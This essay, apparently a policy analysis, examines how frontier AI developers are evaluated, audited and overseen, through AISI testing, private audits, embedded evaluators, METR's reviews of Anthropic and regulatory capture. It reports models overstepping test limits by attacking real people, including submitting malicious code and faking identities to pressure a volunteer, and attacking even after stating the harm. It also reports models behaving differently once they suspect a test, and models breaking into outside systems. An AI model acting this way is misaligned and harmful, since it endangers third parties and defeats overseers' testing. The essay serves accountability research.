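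All of this depends on developers continuing to cooperate. A company can offer one model and withhold another, or stop cooperating after an embarrassing result. The public can read a refusal as a bad sign only if it knows which companies an institute asked. An institute that wants to see next year's model may also hesitate to publish damaging findings about this year's. The GPT-6 Astra report is some evidence that AISI doesn't hesitate much, although outsiders can't tell what it may have left unpublished.

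Voluntary cooperation can give evaluators more access than a legal order would. Developers let AISI switch off safeguards that ordinary users can't, whereas a company under a legal order may provide only what the order lists. This is a good reason to keep cooperation as the normal arrangement, but it isn't an argument against holding a legal power in reserve for companies that refuse. AISI's partners might well cooperate more reliably if such a power existed.

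### The incident of July 2026

Testing a powerful model can be dangerous, as AISI discovered in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise on simulated computer networks, run 122 times, in which seven AI models tried to find a protected piece of data. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see what the models could do at their most capable.

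In ten of the runs, a model went beyond the exercise and took action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake identities to pressure the volunteer in charge into accepting it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

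On 28 July, AISI's security team spotted data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff stopped every run within an hour. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI had no system for watching the tests as they happened, and the team noticed the problem through general security monitoring.

AISI openly acknowledged its other mistakes. In a number of runs, it had set the task up wrongly, which gave the model reason to believe it could succeed only by going outside the exercise. It hadn't told the models to leave real people alone because it hadn't thought that necessary. It had also accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and didn't reconsider soon enough as models improved.

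The last of these is the most worrying, because AISI's job is to know what the latest models can do, and its judgment of them was out of date. The developers had no obvious advantage here. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) notes that the incident was one of several across the industry in which models did things during tests that their operators hadn't intended. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. It resumed most of its work around the start of October, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests.

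### Replaying the attack

On 23 October AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which examined why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. During the original test, Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas" belonging to the exercise, and the investigation examined whether this was an honest mistake.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so during long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the volunteer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, while another AI tool with no internet access generated realistic responses to everything the model did. In separate runs, they stopped and asked the model whether an attack would hurt anyone.

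After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even after 16 additions. When they also inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that an attack would do harm. The result depends partly on the wording of the question, because when the researchers asked only whether the volunteer was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and actions in just three models.

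The researchers think Mythos 5 was engaging in "motivated reasoning", accepting bad arguments because they let it finish the task. It often inferred that the volunteer was an AI program because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these errors, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. All the clearly bad arguments the researchers found also supported the conclusion that the volunteer was simulated. This is weaker evidence because the researchers drew up the list themselves and knew the volunteer was real, so they may have been less likely to notice a bad argument for the right answer.

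Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the others did so in 8% or fewer. Newer Anthropic models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their behaviour, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether the newer models behave better or just recognise the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet.

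AISI did this work skilfully and was careful about what it couldn't establish. It had the models' full written reasoning and exchanged findings with Anthropic, which published its own assessment the same day. Because the two teams talked throughout, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate inquiries would have been. AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, so that METR can do its own review.

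The investigation did not explain why Mythos 5 reasons like this. The researchers suspect that its training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they lacked the detailed information about that training they would need to find out. Anthropic has that information, and AISI has no legal power to demand it.

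## Private auditors and embedded evaluators

Private assessors can sometimes see the kind of internal records that AISI has no power to demand, either because a developer voluntarily gives them access or, in Illinois from 2028, because the law requires it to. The word "audit" is used for several kinds of examination, so a court or legislature that relies on an assessor's report needs to know which kind the assessor carried out.

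### Evaluation, verification and audit

An evaluation measures something about a model, verification determines whether a particular claim is true, and an audit examines a developer against a stated standard. Suppose a developer says that its model cannot give serious help to an attacker. An evaluator who sets the model 20 hacking tasks can conclude that it solved three. Someone verifying the developer's own results can conclude that the developer ran the 400 tests it reported, on the version it released. An auditor can conclude that the developer followed its published safety framework when it decided to release the model.

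All of these conclusions could be true of a model that helps attackers a great deal, if the tests were easy and the framework was lax. A forum that hears only that a model "passed an audit" should ask what the standard was.

### The January 2026 proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private organisations audit AI developers, roughly as accountants audit companies' finances. Governments would accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones, but wouldn't do most of the auditing themselves, because they struggle to hire and keep enough specialists. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate models, so they stand to benefit from demand for auditing, though they may also know best what current evaluations miss.

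The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and harms that emerge from how people use AI, such as emotional dependence. Auditors would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a misleading picture of its developer. A company's public model might be well protected while its staff use another with far fewer safeguards. Engineers might give the audited model a new tool a week after the audit. Or the public service might be secure while the weights sit on a poorly protected server, where a thief could copy them and run the model without any safeguards.

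Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Answers from several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
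| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs, unredacted safety documents, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All weights, training data, decisions and relevant staff | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

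They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

The levels would help a forum without technical staff, because a judge can understand "the auditor took the company's word for this" without understanding the tests. At level 1, auditors take the company's word for most things, so their report is useful evidence about an honest developer's mistakes but gives little protection against a dishonest one.

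The proposal is weakest on standards. An accountant can compare a company's books with detailed accounting rules, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI. They want auditors to draw on laws, industry practice and companies' own commitments, with experts filling the gaps. Two competent auditors could fill them differently and reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

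### What each kind of access can establish

An auditor who can only question a model can expose a dangerous ability but can't rule one out. Switching off the safety filters helps the auditor learn what the model could do if those filters failed. Even simple questioning can be unreliable, because some providers, without telling the evaluator, swap in a weaker version when their service is overloaded or update the model mid-test.

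An auditor who has the model's weights can train the model further to see whether a hidden ability emerges, or look for internal signs that it is deliberately underperforming. An auditor with enough access can also check that the tested model is the one customers use. These checks would not show how the company decided to release the model.

An auditor who compares a company's internal test records with its published risk report can discover that the company ran twenty tests and reported only the best five, which a regulator could not learn from the report alone. Records of computing use can also reveal a training run that the company never mentioned. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may.

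Interviews with staff can reveal how people made decisions in practice, such as whether managers pressed a safety team to approve a release early. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, considers access to people the most important kind of access. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents can achieve no more than an auditor with none. That must be an exaggeration, but an auditor does need someone to explain which documents matter.

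At the end of 2025, most evaluators of frontier models had the same access as ordinary users. Those with greater access rarely had more than a few weeks to use it.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Access doesn't help if the auditor would rather not report what it finds. The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required certain plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of these for a new system with several changes:

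- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Engineers returned to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from using more honest people.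 The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

The finding about payment probably applies to AI too, since an AI auditor that wants another contract has the same reason to please its client. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry could pay auditors instead, though they don't yet recommend any one of these. Assigning auditors at random would be harder. If only five organisations can examine a frontier model and three of them already work with its developer, only two are left to choose from.

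The repeat measurements are the hardest part to copy in AI auditing. In Gujarat, an engineer could put a probe into the same chimney and compare the reading with the auditor's. A second AI auditor could rerun the first one's tests, which would expose invented or careless results. But without an agreed measure of "serious help to an attacker", the second auditor would have no true value to compare with the score. An AI auditor who wanted to please a developer could choose an easy test and report the result honestly.

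A supervisor could instead plant a flaw in a model and see which auditors find it. This would measure their skill, at least with the kinds of flaw that people know how to plant. Gujarat's regulator needed such a test less, because its auditors already knew how to measure smoke and mainly lacked a reason to report it truthfully.

### New York City's hiring law

One AI audit law does have an agreed quantity to measure. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75, which any statistician with the data could check.

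In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit report (18 in total), and the students found only 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants.

The researchers couldn't tell how many of the rest had broken the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer whose audit looks bad can conclude that it never needed one and publish nothing, and outsiders can't tell it apart from an employer that uses no tool. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

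The low numbers are therefore better evidence that the duty was badly drafted than that many companies broke the law. Companies would find it harder to avoid a duty that depended on their revenue than one that depends on their own assessment of their software.

### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

Frontier developers have recently offered outsiders more access than any American law requires. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow the improvement of its models. To make a slowdown verifiable, he proposed that developers host outside evaluators, and said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to do so. The evaluators would get about as much access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a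 finding that merely made it look bad. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) explains what an evaluator gains by working inside the company. For instance, a developer might have software that monitors its internal AI agents and flags dangerous actions. Someone testing the model from outside can't tell whether the software covers every agent or whether anybody reads the flags. An embedded evaluator can trace a flag to the person who should have dealt with it and ask what happened. Sensitive material also doesn't have to leave the premises, which makes it safer for the developer to show.

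Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with how developers monitor their internal agents, what they allow those agents to do, and whether the models have picked up unwanted aims. They want evaluators to:

- work continuously, and have the same access as employees who do similar work
- get a specific reason whenever the developer refuses a request
- publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and say whether any redaction matters to its conclusions
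- take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board and, as the practice matures, to a government body

The last recommendation matters most to a forum with legal powers. Without it, a regulator would learn about a serious problem only from the public report, which may be redacted.

The first trials were small. In March 2026 one person from METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its agents. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They couldn't question the model involved, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

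### Testing stated claims

Outside evaluators used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that long before release, a model can do damage inside the company developing it. Apollo specialises in testing whether models deceive people, and is particularly concerned with scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue aims nobody intended.

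Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each assessment around the developer's safety claims, which the evaluators then try to verify or falsify. Apollo is now trying something like this at OpenAI. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside the company for four months. In Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI lists the four claims they will assess:

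1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not get them to do so.
3. They have not tried to do so during internal use.
4. Reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

The first claim concerns a kind of question that AISI couldn't answer about Mythos 5. Apollo should have a better chance because it will see relevant training data. One log entry could refute the third claim. To confirm it, Apollo would have to search the records of everything the models did and recognise even a subtle attempt, so "we found none" is probably the most it could honestly report.

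Claims like these give lay readers a good basis for judgment. A legislator can compare the company's statement with Apollo's finding and ask about any difference. But an evaluator who checks only the listed claims may miss a danger that nobody thought to write down, so evaluators also need some time to follow up whatever looks odd.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

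Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. It also seems to fall short of AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter calls for access equal to that of a company's highly privileged employees and for publication subject only to a narrow, time-limited redaction process. The rule about conversations is the most worrying restriction, since people often explain what documents leave out. Apollo's right to describe what it couldn't assess partly makes up for this, because a body holding OpenAI to account can then ask the company about those gaps directly.

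Working inside the company may also affect the test results. Krywko reports an experiment by Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, in which models answered more cautiously when they believed they were talking to an employee of an AI company. The effect was small on average, but an embedded evaluator using a staff account might still see slightly better behaviour than the public does, and should repeat some tests from an ordinary account. Working in the company's office may also affect evaluators' loyalties.

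### An auditor for every role

Chiodo also objects that most audit teams don't have the right people. He argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because auditors can't audit a role that none of them could fill.

This is too strict as a general rule. A hospital inspector who has never operated on anyone can still discover that surgeons skipped a safety checklist. Similarly, an auditor who has never trained a model can find out that an engineer reported a problem and nobody replied. But the inspector couldn't tell whether a surgeon had cut in the right place, and an auditor who has never designed the rewards used in training might not notice that they encourage a model to cheat. Chiodo is right about that kind of judgment, and interactional expertise won't be enough for it.

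The objection therefore applies more to an audit of a whole company than to an assessment of a few claims, which needs only the roles relevant to those claims. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks each developer to host several organisations with different specialities, which would partly address the objection. Finding enough people would still be difficult. Brundage and colleagues estimated at the end of 2025 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. If ten developers each needed 20 assessors for six months of every year, the work would occupy the equivalent of 100 of them full-time.

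### Illinois's annual audits

The shortage will matter more once audits are compulsory. Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. California and New York ask such companies only to describe how they use outside assessors, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

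The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. DLA Piper (2026) says the auditor's report must describe whether the developer complied with the law's requirements on safety frameworks. The auditor will therefore largely be checking whether the company kept promises it wrote itself. If a framework promises only to "test for serious cyber risks before release", a company that ran one easy test might pass.

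The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before it became law, says the auditor can't have any other financial interest in the developer and its fee can't depend on the result. These rules are sensible, but an auditor that hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

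Deciding who is qualified to audit will be difficult. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in frontier AI safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Large accounting firms know the auditing standards but have little experience of testing frontier models. METR and Apollo have that experience but few staff. An evaluator already embedded at a developer would know the company well but may not count as independent if the developer pays for the work.

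The most likely solution is for an accounting firm to lead the audit and hire specialists for the technical parts. Brundage and colleagues recommend this kind of arrangement, with the lead auditor responsible for the whole report. But an accountant who can't judge the specialists' tests would have to decide whether to trust the specialists, much as a court does with its experts.

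## Who can judge the evaluator: METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic

Someone who can't judge a developer's tests can rely on an evaluator, but must then judge the evaluator. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) reviewed Anthropic's claims about its own models several times in 2026. In the most detailed review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so METR had to publish its conclusions without it.

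METR is a non-profit based in Berkeley, California. According to METR's *Updates*, it began inside the Alignment Research Center and became a separate organisation in December 2023. METR says its purpose is to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. It has no legal powers, so it sees only what companies agree to show it.

### Two reviews on different terms

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report about the models it had in mid-July, and METR examined two parts of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the danger from misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developer never intended. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) covers how fast Anthropic is improving its models and how much of that speed comes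 from AI. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may have less time to notice problems.

| | Review of 20 October | Assessment of 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Only Anthropic's internal risk report | The internal risk report, scores of unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and about 15 staff interviews |
| Effort | "Relatively lightweight" | Two and a half full-time people, or the equivalent, for eleven weeks |
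| What Anthropic could do | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Redact any non-public information |
| What Anthropic did | Redacted nothing | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had more power over the October review, which it could have vetoed, but it didn't use that power, probably because a short review of one document could reveal little confidential information. METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and none altered a conclusion. An unused veto is still a problem, because if a company can block any review, the public sees only the reviews it allowed and can't tell whether it blocked others.

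Anthropic has since changed its terms. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, it announced on 15 October that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, and that it could not veto their published risk analysis. The October reviewers started before the announcement and didn't have that access.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

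Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests its case on misalignment on eight claims, including that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour without the company knowing. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

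METR had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim in an earlier report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

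METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, again agreed that the risk had been low in July. It added that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A legislator who hears only that "METR agreed with Anthropic" would miss the most useful part of these reviews, which is why the risk is low. It may stay low if the reason is that the safeguards work, but it will rise as the models improve if the reason is that they can't do enough damage. METR found in November that models are improving about twice as fast as they used to.

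### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a great deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

METR also read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

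The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But 1.3 would also have fit the statement, and readers could not tell whether the actual figure was closer to 1.3 or 1.97. An engineer could not have told any better than a legislator, because the obstacle was lack of access rather than lack of expertise.

In both reviews, METR found the private version less reassuring than the public one, on monitoring in October and on speed in November. These two cases are a good reason not to assume that a company's redactions leave the overall impression unchanged, though they don't establish that Anthropic removes material because it is embarrassing.

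### What readers can check

Most of METR's team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

The published part of the case rests on a score that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4.

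METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the rate from 1 to about 1.8, so METR's estimate doesn't contradict what Anthropic had said in public.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make that much harder to believe. METR was able to publish these scores, but Anthropic redacted other important material, including the analysis of what might slow further progress. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

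Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is partly a commercial reason, but it is also a safety reason if faster AI development is dangerous. Both reasons justify the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much each one influenced Anthropic's decisions.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report. If it did, its members would still need someone to interpret training records about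 which, according to METR, both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain.

### Judging METR without the evidence

The public can't repeat METR's analysis, but it can look for the signs that Goldman recommends to novices choosing between experts, and several are encouraging. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic, even for a single miscounted survey answer. It disclosed that its team wasn't unanimous and listed the important evidence it wasn't allowed to discuss. According to Mowshowitz, the team hadn't expected to find much acceleration, so it was probably not just confirming what it already believed.

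These are mostly signs of honesty, but an honest evaluator can still misread the evidence. METR worked from Anthropic's records and interviews. It didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself and wasn't given the chance. White's letter says that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, but this agreement is only weak support for them, because an error in the company's records would have misled both.

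Anthropic's future models may provide a better test. If its scores are rising at 1.9 times the old rate, the models it releases over the next year should make nearly as much progress as two years would have brought at the earlier pace. Outsiders can measure that themselves, although they won't learn from it how much of the gain came from AI.

Some critics think METR's judgment shouldn't carry much weight, however good its analysis is. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough and has only as much authority as Anthropic allows it. The point about authority is clearly right. METR's disclosures about redactions don't answer it, because the public learns from them that something is missing, but Anthropic still doesn't have to produce it.

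### Cotra's case for publishing evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in September that an evaluator's verdict isn't enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wants outside investigators to publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Readers would still have to trust the investigators' honesty, but not their judgment on difficult scientific questions.

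Cotra expects three benefits. Developers would learn what their competitors do about safety in enough detail to try it themselves. Scientists outside the companies, who have much less to gain from moving fast, could take part in setting standards. And outsiders could tell a good evaluator from a careless or overly friendly one, which is directly relevant to judging METR.

Cotra also thinks the current enthusiasm for "verifying" and "auditing" developers' claims is premature. To verify a claim, an evaluator needs a precise claim and an accepted way of measuring it. Cotra says companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions about that risk. Cotra therefore thinks evaluators should first produce evidence by forming hypotheses about what could go wrong and finding ways to test them.

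This differs from Apollo's approach at OpenAI, where the evaluators start from four claims the company has stated. Cotra is probably right that a list like that will leave things out. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff gathering material for METR came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

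But the example also supports verification, because the extra transcripts led to the correction of a specific public claim. An evaluator can check the claims that are precise enough, such as a count of incidents, while still working out how to measure the rest.

Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some things. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which Cotra offers as a good example, left out the prompts and code METR had used. Cotra still thought a careful reader could interpret that investigation about as well as Cotra could, which is not true of the November assessment.

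How far secrecy should limit publication depends on the kind of evidence. Details about which training methods work best would help competitors develop AI faster, and Cotra's first benefit is no reason to share them. Evidence about how often monitoring misses a misbehaving agent would mainly help competitors make their own monitoring safer. It could also show an attacker where the gaps are, so a company might reasonably fix them before publishing. Some evidence of this kind is already public. On 22 October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found new weaknesses. Anthropic's stated reason for the November redactions justifies withholding details of training methods much better than it would justify withholding evidence about monitoring.

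### A second reviewer with full access

Keeping evidence from competitors doesn't require keeping it from every other evaluator. A second reviewer bound by the same confidentiality rules as METR could read the full record and publish a conclusion without revealing any of Anthropic's methods. The public would then only need to check whether the two reviewers agreed, which is much easier than judging either one's analysis.

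The second reviewer's agreement with METR would mean little if the reviewer only read METR's draft and approved it. Somebody other than Anthropic or METR should choose the reviewer, who should start from the raw records and write down an estimate before seeing METR's. AISI, which already works with Anthropic, might be a good choice. The Commons committee could ask AISI to report back, so that the committee would not have to handle the secrets itself.

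Each additional reviewer is another person through whom confidential information could leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A reviewer working on Anthropic's premises and computers would add less risk than one who took copies away.

An evaluator can also review the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) judged Anthropic's redactions to an earlier report, which METR had read in full, against four criteria. Such a review would be useful for every risk report, but it wouldn't have been enough in November, when the redactions were to METR's own work. Delayed publication might help in that case. Training details lose much of their commercial value as newer methods replace them, so Anthropic could agree to release the evidence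 after, say, a year. That would be too late for a decision about the current models, but outsiders could then check how good METR's judgment had been.

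## Capture of regulators, advisers and auditors

An overseer is captured when its judgment steadily shifts away from the public's interests and towards those of the organisations it oversees. Even a reviewer who can read every record may be too sympathetic to the company to judge it fairly. Capture can happen to a regulator, a parliamentary adviser or a private auditor, and it is hardest to notice when the people relying on them can't check their work.

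### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler made the idea of regulatory capture famous in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because governments can give them benefits they can't get from the market, such as protection from competitors. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which hadn't allowed any new major airline to start since its creation in 1938.

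Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test for capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) than Stigler's theory, which makes it easy to suspect capture whenever a rule suits the companies it covers. They say anyone alleging capture should state what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry worked for the change in a way that could plausibly have caused it. They also distinguish strong capture from weak. As von Knebel summarises the distinction, strong capture leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, while weak capture leaves it with much worse regulation than it could have had.

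Capture can work through money and jobs but also, less obviously, through information and culture. In 2010 the law professor Wendy Wagner described information capture, in which companies send an agency so much technical material that only groups with large staffs can keep up, and the agency ends up working mostly with what the companies gave it. American agencies can't simply ignore this material, because a court may overturn a rule if the agency didn't consider the comments it received. In 2014 James Kwak, another law professor, described cultural capture, in which regulators adopt an industry's views because they identify with its people, admire their status or know them socially.

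An inspector might accept a developer's weak tests as good enough for any of at least five reasons, only three of which count as capture.

| Why the inspector accepted the tests | Name | What would point to this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector hopes for a job at the company | Material capture | The inspector is gentler with possible employers than with other companies |
| The company sent 40,000 pages a week before the deadline, so the inspector relied on its summary | Information capture | The summary leaves out problems that appear in the full record |
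| The inspector thinks of the engineers as colleagues and doesn't like to doubt them | Cultural capture | Inspectors who are new to the company ask harder questions |
| Only the company's staff could explain the tests | Dependence | The inspector's view changes once an outside expert is available |
| The inspector examined the tests carefully and thought they were good | Honest agreement | Inspectors with no ties to the company agree |

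Dependence is the easiest problem to confuse with capture, because dependent and captured inspectors both repeat what the company told them. A dependent inspector will usually welcome a second source, but a captured one may not see the need for it.

Carpenter and Moss's test requires evidence of intent, so it is an awkward fit for cultural capture, which can grow out of friendships that nobody planned. The test is still worth applying, because without it a critic can treat any contact between an overseer and a company as proof of capture.

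### Why scarce expertise raises the risk

*Law Proofing the Future* lists three conditions that make an industry prone to capture: fast innovation, regulators who know less than the companies, and resources concentrated in a few firms. Frontier AI meets all three. It also has very few people who can examine a model properly, and those people are also able to build models or write the rules for them.

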